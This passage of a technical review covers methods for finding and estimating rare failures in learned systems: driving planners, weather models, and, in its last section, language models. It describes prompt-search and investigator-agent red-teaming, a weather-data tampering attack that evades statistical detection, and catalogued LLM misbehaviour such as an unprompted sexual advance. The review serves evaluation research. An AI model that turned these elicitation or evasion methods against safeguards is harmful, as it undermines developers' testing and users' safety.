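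The predictor works only if the earlier agents failed in similar ways. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried it on a simulated car that had learned to brake, and found that the predictor's quality varied widely with the training process. Over ten failures, the predictor still needed an average of 24 episodes to find one, compared with 30,298 for random testing. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to earlier failures needed 6. The paper did not measure the accuracy of an estimated failure rate.

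In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model to produce the failures. Their method, DiFS, first simulates random disturbances, such as sensor errors, and records how close each brings the system to failure. The diffusion model learns to generate disturbances that bring the system to a specified distance from failure. DiFS then samples disturbances for a smaller distance, simulates them, tightens its distance threshold and retrains the model, repeating these steps until the threshold reaches actual failure.

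The DiFS experiments covered five problems with up to 1,200 random numbers. The rarest failure was a simulated lunar lander missing its pad, at a rate of 5.6 in 10 million. Measuring that rate by plain sampling required two billion simulations, which would take 520 days on one processor core. DiFS used 100,000 simulations. The baselines included the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a mixture of Gaussians to the samples closest to failure, and adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for a likely failure. Coverage is the share of genuine failures found by plain sampling that have a generated failure close by.

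| Method | Lander: draws that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16 autopilot: draws that fail | F-16 autopilot: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | no failures | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures more often than DiFS but found almost none of their variety, so an evaluator who judged the methods by how often they produced failures would have chosen the wrong one.

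The 67% is the share of the trained model's samples that fail, so it doesn't measure how often the lander fails in ordinary use. DiFS doesn't estimate that rate, and its training doesn't reweight the samples to match their ordinary probabilities. A diffusion model can in principle provide the density that importance sampling needs, but Delecki and colleagues didn't test this. Their coverage scores depend on 1,000 failures found by plain sampling, which an evaluator won't have when the failure is very rare.

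### From the scorer's rate to the real one

All these methods estimate how often the scorer flags a failure, including false alarms. With subset simulation, the evaluator can correct for false alarms by multiplying the estimated rate by the fraction of a random selection that reviewers confirm, because the final failing vectors represent the flagged failures in their natural proportions. If the estimated rate is one in a million and reviewers confirm 60% of the selection, the corrected rate is 6 in 10 million. With importance sampling, the evaluator must weight each reviewed picture by its w when calculating that fraction. Neither correction accounts for failures that the scorer misses.

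The evaluator can also test the estimator against plain sampling, which Zuev notes engineers often use to check other methods. To do this, the evaluator lowers the threshold t until about one picture in 1,000 counts as a failure, so that 100,000 random pictures give the rate to within 10%. If subset simulation or importance sampling gives a clearly different rate at that threshold, its estimate for the rarer failure can't be trusted. Agreement is encouraging, but the method could still miss a region that appears only at the higher threshold.

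## Searching learned models of traffic and weather

The rates in the previous section depend on the known distribution of the noise. A tester who uses a generator as a simulator also needs to know how plausible a traffic scene or weather pattern is in the real world, and no formula gives that. Most methods learn it from recorded data, which contain hardly any of the crashes and extreme weather that the tester wants to find.

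### How STRIVE turns a recorded scene into a crash

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) introduced STRIVE in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. STRIVE tests a self-driving car's planner, the software that predicts what other vehicles will do and chooses the car's path. The method takes eight-second clips from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, and changes how the other vehicles move until one of them collides with the planner's car.

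The traffic model behind STRIVE has a separate latent for each vehicle, a list of 32 numbers that determines how that vehicle drives. A prior network takes the map and each vehicle's past movements, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over each vehicle's latent. A decoder then turns all the latents into trajectories. At each time step, it predicts how each vehicle accelerates and turns, and a simple steering model computes where the vehicle goes next, so even an improbable latent can't make a car jump sideways.

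The search has six steps:

1. Keep the first two seconds of the clip fixed, and find latents that reproduce the other six.
2. Decode the latents and let the planner drive through the resulting traffic.
3. Adjust a latent for the planner's own car so that its decoded trajectory stays close to what the planner did.
4. Move the other vehicles' latents a small step down the gradient of a loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 200 rounds.
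6. Look for a path on which the planner's car would have avoided the collision, and discard the scene if there is none.

The search includes step 3 because the planner provides no gradient, so it differentiates through the traffic model's imitation of the planner instead. For a rule-based planner, the imitation finished 1.23 m from the planner's real position, which is tolerable for a car about 4 m long. Searching a scene with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes. Estimating gradients from repeated runs of the planner was about 40 times slower.

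The loss in step 4 is the sum of four terms:

L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll.

L_init keeps the latents near those of the recorded scene, and L_coll keeps the other vehicles on the road and stops them from hitting one another. The term that causes the crash is

L_adv = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ dᵢₜ², with δᵢₜ = e^(−dᵢₜ) / Σⱼ Σₛ e^(−dⱼₛ),

where dᵢₜ is the distance between vehicle i and the planner's car at time t. The weights δ add up to 1 and are largest at the closest approach. With distances in metres, a vehicle 2 m away gets about 3,000 times the weight of one 10 m away, so the search concentrates on whichever vehicle is best placed to collide. Nobody has to choose the adversary beforehand. STRIVE does set the weight to zero for vehicles behind the planner's car, to discourage deliberate rear-end collisions.

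### A prior fitted to data without collisions

The prior term penalises latents that the prior network makes improbable:

L_prior = −(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ log p(zᵢ),

where N is the number of vehicles, zᵢ is the latent of vehicle i, and wᵢ is its weight. With the same large weight on every vehicle, Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to produce a collision at all. The training data contain no collisions, so driving into another car is improbable under the prior. The training procedure adds to the effect, because it also penalises collisions in scenes that the traffic model samples.

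Rempe and colleagues therefore vary the weight by vehicle. It is close to 1 for vehicles that stay well clear of the planner's car and falls towards 0.005 for the likely adversary. The weight in L_init also falls, from 0.5 to 0.05. This lets one vehicle behave strangely while the others drive normally, and stops the search from sending every car at the planner at once.

The drawback is that the prior constrains the adversary least, although whether the crash is believable depends on the adversary's behaviour. The adversary is limited only by a two-hundredth of the usual penalty, the steering model, the edge of the road and a weakened pull towards its recorded path.

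The data can't determine how improbable a crash should be, so no other weight would have been clearly right. Rempe and colleagues started from 1,200 clips, or under three hours of driving. By the rule of 3, 1,200 clips without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below about one in 400 clips. The true rate could be a thousand times lower and the clips would look the same. They also don't show what drivers do in the second before impact. The network therefore extrapolates the density that the prior gives to a crash. Rempe and colleagues balanced the terms of the loss by looking at a small set of generated scenes. Output penalties in image models conflict with rare failures in a similar way, but there the generator's ordinary output at least defines the right answer.

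### How realistic and useful the crashes are

Rempe and colleagues measured the learned prior's contribution by comparing STRIVE with a baseline that optimises one vehicle's accelerations directly. The baseline uses the same steering model and penalises harsh acceleration, but has no traffic model. The planner in this test only replays the recorded drive.

| Measure | Baseline | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
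| Adversary's acceleration (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Adversary hits the edge of the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the nearest recorded trajectory (m) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Negative log-likelihood of the adversary's latent | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Crashes with a way out | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE did better than the baseline on every measure. The likelihood comparison is partly circular, since STRIVE optimises likelihood and the baseline does not, but the acceleration and road-edge measures don't depend on the prior.

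On average, STRIVE's adversaries are far from ordinary driving and lie well outside the prior's typical set, though they are much closer to it than the baseline's. Their average negative log-likelihood is 323, while a random draw of 32 independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1 averages about 45. The prior network chooses its own standard deviations, but they would have to be in the thousands for random draws to average 323.

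With the rule-based planner, which reacts to other traffic, the search caused a collision in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% when the same scenes were left unchanged. These percentages cover fewer than 500 scenes, because a filter first removed clips in which no vehicle came near enough to cause a crash. Step 6 found a way to avoid 86.8% of the collisions.

That check removes tests that no driver could pass, such as those where the car is boxed in from several sides. But it optimises the escape using the adversary's future movements. Some escapes may therefore require braking before anything looks wrong, and not braking at that point isn't a planner error.

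The STRIVE scenes helped improve the planner. After being tuned on ordinary driving, it crashed in 68.6% of held-out STRIVE scenes and 4.6% of ordinary ones. Adding STRIVE scenes to the tuning data lowered the crash rate to 51.4% in STRIVE scenes but raised it to 6.0% in ordinary ones, because a single set of parameters had to work for both kinds of driving. Rempe and colleagues then gave the planner a second set of parameters for dangerous moments and trained a classifier to decide when to use it. With this change, the planner crashed in 54.3% of STRIVE scenes and still 4.6% of ordinary ones.

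Many of the remaining crashes were head-on or from behind, and in most of those no parameter setting helped. The planner follows its lane strictly and cannot swerve. A tester can see that this is a design fault without knowing how often drivers stray into oncoming traffic, so a crash can be useful even when its likelihood is unknown.

### Realistic compared with what

*DiffScene* (Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, 2025) replaces the latents with a diffusion model that generates the whole path of one surrounding vehicle. It uses guidance instead of searching over noise. At each denoising step, it moves the path up the gradient of an objective that rewards the vehicle for approaching or hitting the tested car, for preventing that car from finishing its route, and for driving at a normal speed.

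The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. DiffScene caused collisions in 85% of scenes where two cars negotiate a crossing, 87% where one runs a red light and 79% at a right turn. STRIVE, adapted to the same simulator, caused collisions in 72%, 73% and 53%.

DiffScene's paths also appeared much more realistic. Their average distance from harmless driving was 0.19 in the crossing scenes, compared with 94.78 for STRIVE. But the harmless driving came from a reinforcement-learning agent in CARLA, not a human, and the diffusion model was trained on 6,995 trajectories from agents of that kind. The comparison therefore favours a method that imitates its training data.

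STRIVE's enormous distance is hard to reconcile with the 0.72 m that Rempe and colleagues measured on recorded traffic. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger distance to weak limits on how far STRIVE's paths may depart from harmless ones. They also ran STRIVE with its original parameters, which Rempe and colleagues had tuned by eye on nuScenes scenes, so the result may mainly show that parameters tuned this way don't carry over to a new simulator.

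The number of guidance steps controls the trade-off between danger and realism. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 30 per denoising step, collisions became more common and the paths moved further from harmless driving. Testers who report a collision rate should also report how far the scenes are from the reference, because they can improve either figure by making the other worse.

DiffScene's objective has no term for whether the tested car could avoid the crash, but training a driver on its scenes suggests that most of the crashes are avoidable. The driver initially crashed in 90% of a test set that mixed scenes from all the methods. After further training on DiffScene's scenes, it crashed in 26%. It also left less of the route unfinished, so it had not just learned to stand still. Training on STRIVE's scenes lowered the crash rate only to 76%.

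### Putting the prior on sensor noise

A crash can be very rare even when all of its causes are ordinary. A tester who has a distribution for those causes doesn't need data that contains crashes. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated four-way intersection.

The tested car approaches from the south and measures another car's relative position and velocity 23 times. Each measurement consists of four numbers with Gaussian error, so a run has 92 noise values with a known distribution. The other car follows a standard formula for keeping its distance, with some random variation. The noise distribution doesn't penalize collisions, so the tester doesn't need to relax it for any car.

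Wang and colleagues train a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that cause crashes. Training proceeds in stages, as in DiFS, but their model also takes the cars' starting positions and speeds as input, so one model covers many starting situations. Their method needs no gradient through the simulator.

They then ran plain sampling until it had found more than 1,000 failures for each direction the other car might come from, which is rarely feasible in such studies. This took a computer cluster three weeks, and the rarest case needed 707 million simulations.

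| Other car comes from | Collisions under random noise, per million runs | Collisions among the model's samples | Share of real failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21% | 80% |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 43% |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 78% |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 90% |

For the rarest case, the trained model produced crashes about 150,000 times as often as random noise, while the cross-entropy method, using a single Gaussian, found no crashes. For the most common case, the model produced crashes only six times as often as random noise after 90 hours of training.

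The generated crashes mostly resembled those that random noise causes in this simulator. In the western case, though, the model missed more than half of their variety, which a tester would not have known without 50 million simulations to compare against.

This kind of realism depends on how realistic the assumed noise is. Wang and colleagues set the noise level to make failures frequent enough to study. The printed variance is 1/0.15, or a standard deviation of about 2.6 units, on a road with lanes 0.04 units wide. Unless the simulator rescales the noise, no real sensor would be that inaccurate. The rates in the table therefore describe the simulated setup, and the study is mainly useful for testing a method where the right answer is known.

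### Making a heatwave hotter

In weather forecasting, the starting state takes the place of the noise vector. It is an estimate of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure across the globe. The estimate is always slightly wrong, and small errors grow, so forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with small random differences. An evaluator looking for extremes can instead use the gradient of the forecast temperature with respect to the starting state.

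Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, did this for the heatwave that struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021, when Lytton in Canada reached 49.6°C. They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves physical equations for the large-scale movement of the air and leaves smaller processes, such as clouds, to a neural network. Each run started on 21 June, eight days before the peak, and lasted 11 days. The search minimised

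β T_ref / T̄ + Σᵢ λᵢ (Δxᵢ / x_ref,i)²,

where T̄ is the average temperature near the surface over the region and the last five days, Δxᵢ is the change to variable i at the start, and T_ref and x_ref,i set the scales. A hotter forecast lowers the first term, and a larger change to the starting state raises the second.

After 75 steps, the heatwave was up to 3.7°C more intense than in the hottest member of a 75-member ensemble. Both were simulated by NeuralGCM, whose forecast from eight days ahead had underestimated the real peak by about 6°C, so the difference does not measure how much hotter the real event could have been. It is not an upper limit either, because the peak temperature was still rising, from 37.0°C after 50 steps to 38.9°C after 75.

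Whittaker and Di Luca point out that 50 search steps beat the 75-member ensemble with a third fewer iterations. But if each step takes as much compute as four ordinary runs, 50 steps take as much as a 200-member ensemble, which would probably contain hotter members than the 75-member one.

They offer several physical checks. The changes had little effect at first and more as the peak approached. The hotter run had stronger high pressure over the region and more pronounced large waves in the jet stream, which go with heatwaves. Wind and humidity near the ground were at the low end of the ensemble's range, as expected in stagnant heat. A search with a finer grid again produced a run hotter than any of 75 ensemble members. These checks would catch a crude artefact, such as a hot spot with no weather pattern to explain it, but not an error in how strongly NeuralGCM converts a given pattern into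 heat, since both grids use the same kind of model.

Whittaker and Di Luca also compare the size of the changes with the spread of the ensemble. The largest temperature change in the 75-step run was 5.0°C, while ensemble members differed from their average by up to 7.6°C. For the eastward wind, the figures were 5.6 and 12.7 metres per second. This comparison has the same weakness as a norm test because it ignores how the changes are arranged.

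A better penalty would use the covariance matrix B of the errors in the starting state:

R(Δx) = ½ Δxᵀ B⁻¹ Δx.

For Gaussian errors, this penalty is the negative log-density of the change, up to an additive constant. It penalizes changes heavily in directions where the estimate is usually accurate and lightly where it is usually poor. The penalty that Whittaker and Di Luca used divides each change by the variable's average value, which has little to do with how accurately the variable is known. Even with the right B, the tester should measure how far the change extends in the direction the search took.

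### False extremes from ordinary-sized errors

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) shows that size can be badly misleading. It examines whether someone could distort forecasts from GenCast by tampering with weather observations. GenCast is a diffusion model from Google that generates the next state of the weather from the last two. In the terms used for image generators, the attack changes the condition c and leaves the noise z random.

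They kept the average change to each variable at zero and let the changes increase the overall error by at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. The background error is the gap between a short forecast and the final estimate of the current weather. They considered 0.25% a cautious figure for the influence of one satellite among about a hundred.

That limit allows larger changes than it seems to. The variances of independent errors add, so a 0.25% increase in standard deviation allows changes whose own standard deviation is √(1.0025² − 1), or about 7%, of the background error's. These changes are still small compared with the errors forecasters accept every day.

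Yet across 100 populated places, with changes made two days ahead, an average increase of 0.08% was enough to turn a normal forecast of temperature or wind into an extreme one. At the full limit, the average temperature forecast rose by 24.6°C. Imgrund and colleagues could also hide real events, as when they removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan from a forecast for South Asia.

Imgrund and colleagues then tested whether a forecaster could detect the changes by checking if the total error was larger than usual. They assumed that the normal error is constant and exactly known, which makes detection easier. The test still caught only about 3% of the changes that produced false extremes of temperature or wind, and 0.2% of those that produced false rain. They conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

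That conclusion is broader than the test supports. Total variance is another measure of size, and it too ignores how likely a change's direction is. The 0.08% increase corresponds to changes with 4% of the background error's standard deviation. Across the more than five million numbers in GenCast's state, those changes have a combined length of about 90 standard deviations. If the natural errors were independent, they would practically never extend that far in a direction fixed in advance. Real errors at neighbouring points and heights are correlated, which makes some directions far more likely, so testing whether the changes are realistic would require B.

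This hardly matters to someone worried about sabotage, because a saboteur chooses the direction, but it matters a great deal to an evaluator. The study shows that GenCast is very sensitive to certain small changes, but not that ordinary measurement errors would ever cause a false hurricane warning. A warning that only those chosen changes produce would be a false finding of the off-distribution kind, even though each altered number looks normal.

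Looking at the altered forecasts doesn't reliably show whether they are realistic. When Imgrund and colleagues hid a European heatwave from July 2006, the altered forecast gave temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which they describe as unnaturally mild. In the altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, the storm released its rain over the ocean and weakened before landfall, which looked plausible.

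### Looking for plausible changes instead

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) uses GenCast to look for changes to the atmosphere that would reduce a downpour. The distant goal is weather control, for which changes that exploit GenCast's errors would be useless. The paper takes all 219 events in 2022 that exceeded a threshold for extreme rain and alters the wind and temperature 12 hours before the forecast period ends.

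They compared two ways of finding the changes. The first adjusts the numbers in the weather state directly, using a method adapted from Imgrund and colleagues. The second guides GenCast while it generates that state, so that the remaining denoising steps can pull each adjustment back towards weather like that in the training data.

Direct changes removed 95% of the rain in the target areas, while guidance removed between 31% and 85%, depending on its strength. Even at its strongest, guidance altered the rain forecast for the rest of the world about a fifth as much as direct changes did. Guidance moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas, but in some cases, including one in India and one in Mozambique, direct changes removed the rain without moving it elsewhere.

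Ueyama and colleagues then ran three plausibility tests. The most convincing, because it relies on knowledge from outside the model, was of the height of the changes. Heavy rain of this kind forms mainly in the lower and middle troposphere. Guidance made its largest changes there, while the direct method made its largest changes higher up.

Another test measured how far GenCast's internal activations moved from those it produces on real weather. Guidance kept them closer, but the test relies on GenCast to measure realism, so an error in GenCast would go unnoticed.

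The remaining test fed the changes to GraphCast, a forecasting model with a different design. In cases from India and Brazil, the guided and direct changes both reduced the rain. In a case from Japan, the guided changes reduced it partly and the direct changes failed. Three cases are too few to establish a difference between the methods. An artefact of one model should not work in another, so the direct changes that worked in India and Brazil were either partly physical or exploited weaknesses that the two networks share. The networks may well share some, since both learned from reanalysis data, which are records of past weather that combine observations with a forecasting model.

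This result and the finding by Seo and colleagues that guidance produced many impossible crashes can both hold, because the studies compared guidance with different methods. Seo and colleagues compared it with a penalised search over noise, whereas Ueyama and colleagues compared it with changing the weather state directly. Guidance could easily fall between those two methods in realism, since its changes pass through part of the denoising process and those of a noise search pass through all of it.

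### A real extreme or an error of the model

Learned weather models have little data on extremes. Whittaker and Di Luca compared NeuralGCM with 40 years of records and found close agreement, but an event that happens once in 1,000 years has only a 4% chance of appearing in so short a period. The agreement is therefore almost no evidence of the model's accuracy at temperatures above the hottest on record.

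The errors can be in either direction. NeuralGCM's hot extremes were slightly cooler than those in the record, and it lacks the feedback from drying soil that makes real heatwaves worse, so Whittaker and Di Luca think their estimate is probably conservative. They also cite work in which purely learned models underestimated the 2021 peak. But a search that maximises temperature looks for the starting states from which the model overheats most, so it can find large errors even in a model that is too cool on average.

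Generating more extremes from the same model doesn't help distinguish realistic ones from model errors. For example, *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) uses a generative model to produce 1,000 different 66-hour weather sequences that all end in the same disaster, such as Hurricane Ian. The paper notes that some may not be physically realistic. If the model misrepresents how hurricanes form, many of the thousand sequences may repeat the error.

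Gradients can also help identify the source of a forecast error. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Swanson et al. (2026) start from the recorded weather and adjust GraphCast's inputs to make a forecast more accurate over longer and longer periods. If a small adjustment removes most of the error, the starting state probably caused it. However, an optimiser can also find a wrong starting state whose effects cancel the model's own errors. Repeating the forecast from the adjusted state in another model helps to rule that out. Whittaker and Di Luca describe an earlier study that adjusted GraphCast's inputs in this way for the 2021 heatwave and got consistent results with the adjusted inputs in Pangu-Weather, another learned model.

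A conventional weather model gives a more independent check because it calculates the weather from physical equations rather than learning it from past records. Whittaker and Di Luca recommend such a test for their heatwave but did not run one. A tester could start the conventional model from the optimised state, the unaltered state and several states with random changes of the same size. If only the optimised state led to much greater heat, the way the extreme heat developed would not be peculiar to NeuralGCM.

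A negative result would be harder to interpret. Ueyama and colleagues explain that conventional models need a starting state in which pressure, wind and temperature balance one another. A change that upsets this balance may soon die out, even if the weather it would lead to is possible. The tester should therefore measure how much of the change survives the first few hours. If it disappears at once, the test is inconclusive. If it survives and no extra heat follows, NeuralGCM was probably wrong.

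Even a positive result doesn't show how likely the starting state is. Random ensembles in a conventional model avoid that problem because every member starts from an ordinary error. Whittaker and Di Luca cite one such study of the 2021 heatwave, in which 500 climate-model runs with tiny random differences produced five-day temperatures up to 2.9°C above the original run. The study measured heat differently, so its figure isn't directly comparable with 3.7°C, but it shows that the model could produce a considerably hotter event without any optimisation. A gradient search could help choose promising starting dates and weather patterns for such ensembles.

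Traffic has no equivalent of the equations of the atmosphere. A detailed vehicle simulator can check whether a car could take a bend at a given speed or stop before an impact, so it can identify crashes that depend on impossible braking. It can't determine whether a driver would pull out in front of an oncoming car. For that, a tester has to check records of real crashes and near misses. If the same manoeuvre appears there, the tester no longer has to rely on a prior fitted to uneventful driving to judge whether it is realistic.

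## Language models: natural prompts and rare outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it computes. These random picks correspond to the noise vector z, and the prompt corresponds to the condition c. Searches for failures usually change the prompt, because the right prompt can make a very rare response common. The evaluator therefore needs to know which prompts people send, but the distribution of those prompts has no known formula, unlike the distribution of Gaussian noise.

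### Gradients over words

SAGE's prompt search followed gradients over embeddings because there is no gradient from one word to the next. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead uses gradients to rank replacement tokens directly. It represents each token as a row of 48,262 numbers, one per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token present and 0 elsewhere. The gradient with respect to that row estimates how much the score would change if any other token replaced it. For a 30-token prompt, one backward pass ranks about 1.4 million possible replacements. The estimates are accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so the search still has to run the model on the new prompt to check whether the score rose.

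The score also has to come from the model's own probabilities, such as the probability of a particular next token. If a judge scores the finished response instead, the gradient can't reach the prompt, because the response is a series of discrete choices.

Most strings of tokens are not language, so an unconstrained search tends to return gibberish. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) say that prompt optimisation finds strings that real users are unlikely to produce. A failure that only such a string can cause is an off-distribution artefact.

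### What a fluency penalty measures

The usual remedy is to have a second language model m judge how likely the prompt x is as text. The search then maximises

s(x) + λ log p_m(x), where p_m(x) = Π p_m(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here s(x) is the failure score that the prompt x leads to, and λ sets how much weight the prompt's likelihood gets relative to that score. A prompt that is a thousand times less likely than another has to score 6.9λ higher to be chosen over it.

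Every added word lowers p_m(x), so the penalty favours short, bland prompts, much as the Gaussian density favours the all-zero vector. Wu and Hilton instead apply a KL penalty to a whole distribution of prompts. Unlike the single-prompt penalty, the KL penalty also rewards variety. As with images, the best distribution is q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(s(x)/T), where p is the reference distribution and T the penalty weight. An evaluator searching for one prompt at a time can keep log p_m(x) within the range of real prompts of the same length.

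Limiting the search to a list of candidate words is a stricter constraint. SAGE takes its candidates from a language model, and Wu and Hilton's search proposes only tokens with nonzero probability under the reference distribution.

A fluency penalty doesn't ensure that anyone would send the prompt. "Please list the lighthouses of Portugal in order of their keepers' shoe sizes" is fluent, but it's hard to imagine a user typing it. The penalty also discourages spelling mistakes, pasted error messages and sentences that change language halfway through, all of which appear in real prompts. A language model trained on books and websites has learned what people publish, which differs from what they ask a chatbot.

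### Training a model to write the prompts

The reference distribution can also be built into a model that writes prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train such a model to approximate the posterior distribution over prompts, given a target behaviour B:

p(x | B) ∝ p(x) P(B | x).

This is Wu and Hilton's formula with T = 1 and s(x) = log P(B | x). Li and colleagues first train a reverse model to generate a prompt from a given response. They then use reinforcement learning to make the prompts more likely to produce the target behaviour, and a further step to make them more varied. The trained investigator can propose prompts for a new behaviour without a new search.

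Reinforcement learning struggles when the behaviour is rare, because nearly every prompt earns a reward of zero. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of the research organisation Transluce describes a way round this. A separate proposal model supplies the responses, which gives a smoother reward and a lower bound on the tested model's propensity to behave badly. Importance sampling leads to a bound of this kind. If the proposal r writes only responses y that show the behaviour, then

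log P(B | x) ≥ E_r[ log p(y | x) − log r(y | x) ],

where p(y | x) is the probability that the tested model gives response y. Suppose the tested model's log-probability for these responses averages 9.2 below the proposal's. The behaviour then occurs in at least e^(−9.2), or one in 10,000, of the tested model's responses to that prompt. The bound is exact if the proposal writes bad responses in the same proportions as the tested model does, and too low otherwise.

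Transluce says in its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page that it used this method, called the propensity bound (PRBO), to train agents to write realistic prompts, and that it tested models including Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5. The bound is about responses to a given prompt, so it doesn't measure how often anyone would send that prompt.

The same gap affects a much larger collection, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026). It catalogues over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, each triggered by a single user prompt. One search method used the models' internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and another generated and tested prompts in bulk. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian.

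Another model, Inkling, made a sexual advance to a user who had asked about grout cleaner. The prompt sounds natural, but it mentions a total mess, getting dirty and being on hands and knees. A real user could write that, though most questions about grout would not combine all three.

Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the rates by drawing many responses to the prompts in each pattern. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them. These rates would help a developer reproduce a fault, but they don't measure how many users would encounter it.

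The scorer also made errors. A language model judged each response against a list of yes-or-no questions, and an early version of the list led it to classify putting ice on the skin as a recommendation to self-harm. People reviewed what the search had found, and a language model revised the questions until the judge consistently agreed with the reviewers. Reviewing the search results was important because ordinary responses would rarely have exposed the error.

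### Finding failures without gradients

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, need only the tested model's answers. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the failure score of an untried question and gives the uncertainty of its prediction. It starts with results from other models or benchmarks, so it already has some idea of which questions are hard. ProEval considers only questions for which

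μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ t,

where μ is the predicted score, σ the uncertainty, β a chosen weight and t the failure threshold. From these it picks the one with the largest σ, to avoid testing the same weakness repeatedly. It can also show likely failures to a language model and ask for a new, harder question, with or without a change of topic.

The main experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions per run. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new ones.

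| How the questions were chosen | Failures, general reasoning | Failures, school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, at random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Existing questions, chosen by ProEval | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions, modelled on random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New questions, modelled on likely failures | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| The same, with changes of topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

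In maths, most of the gain came from choosing the examples well. In general reasoning, the version with topic changes found fewer failures than unguided writing, though its questions were more varied. The advantage over unguided writing was larger on GPT-5, where a version that also adapted its text features to past results found failures in 18.9% of reasoning questions, compared with 5.1%.

If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues checked 80 of the generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered eight incorrectly. Of these eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five, a different wrong answer on two, and the right answer with faulty reasoning on one. They conclude that the reported failure rates are too low, which fits this small sample.

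ProEval also estimates a model's average error on a benchmark, often to within one percentage point after testing between 1 and 27 questions. This saves a lot of work when comparing models, but the estimate is too coarse to distinguish a failure rate of zero from one in a thousand. Relying on the average also means assuming that the benchmark's questions represent the questions of interest, and exam-style puzzles are a small part of what users ask.

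### Rates when sampling sees no failure

Wu and Hilton studied much rarer events. They estimated how often a small language model's most likely next token is a particular target when the prompt comes from a known distribution. They used eight distributions, including English words, Spanish words and pieces of Python code, and drew nearly every token independently of the others. They ran 4.3 billion prompts per distribution to find the true rates, then chose targets with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was allowed about 65,000 runs. With that many runs, random sampling has about a 6% chance of producing a target whose rate is one in a million.

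Two of their methods use importance sampling. The first raises the probability of tokens with favourable gradients, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), tests artificial internal states instead of searching for a prompt. It records the model's internal state just before the output for each of the 65,000 prompts and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial states and counts how many would produce the target.

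The table gives the average loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high would have a loss of 1.48. Even these figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true rates in practice. They also report that prompt searches often fail to find the rarest targets and so return an estimate of zero.

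A search can fail even when the rate is not zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Nobody can find a prompt that gives a chosen hash, but it's easy to estimate the rate by treating the hash as random. QLD is an early attempt at this kind of reasoning, but its two parts are not really independent, and it still did worse than importance sampling when given extra samples.

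Parulekar and Liu instead move through the internal states in stages, as subset simulation does with noise, using gradients to guide each move. Their method did better than QLD on the 1-layer and 4-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. QLD could do better when underestimates were penalised much more, because it tends to overestimate. Both methods can count internal states that no prompt would produce, so off-distribution artefacts are again a problem.

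All these rates depend on prompts that hardly resemble real ones. The English distribution, for instance, produces strings of mostly unrelated words. Wu and Hilton suggest that an artificial distribution could still be useful if it were wide enough to give some probability to every input a model might receive. Any sign of catastrophic behaviour would then matter, however low the estimated rate, provided the behaviour couldn't happen by accident.

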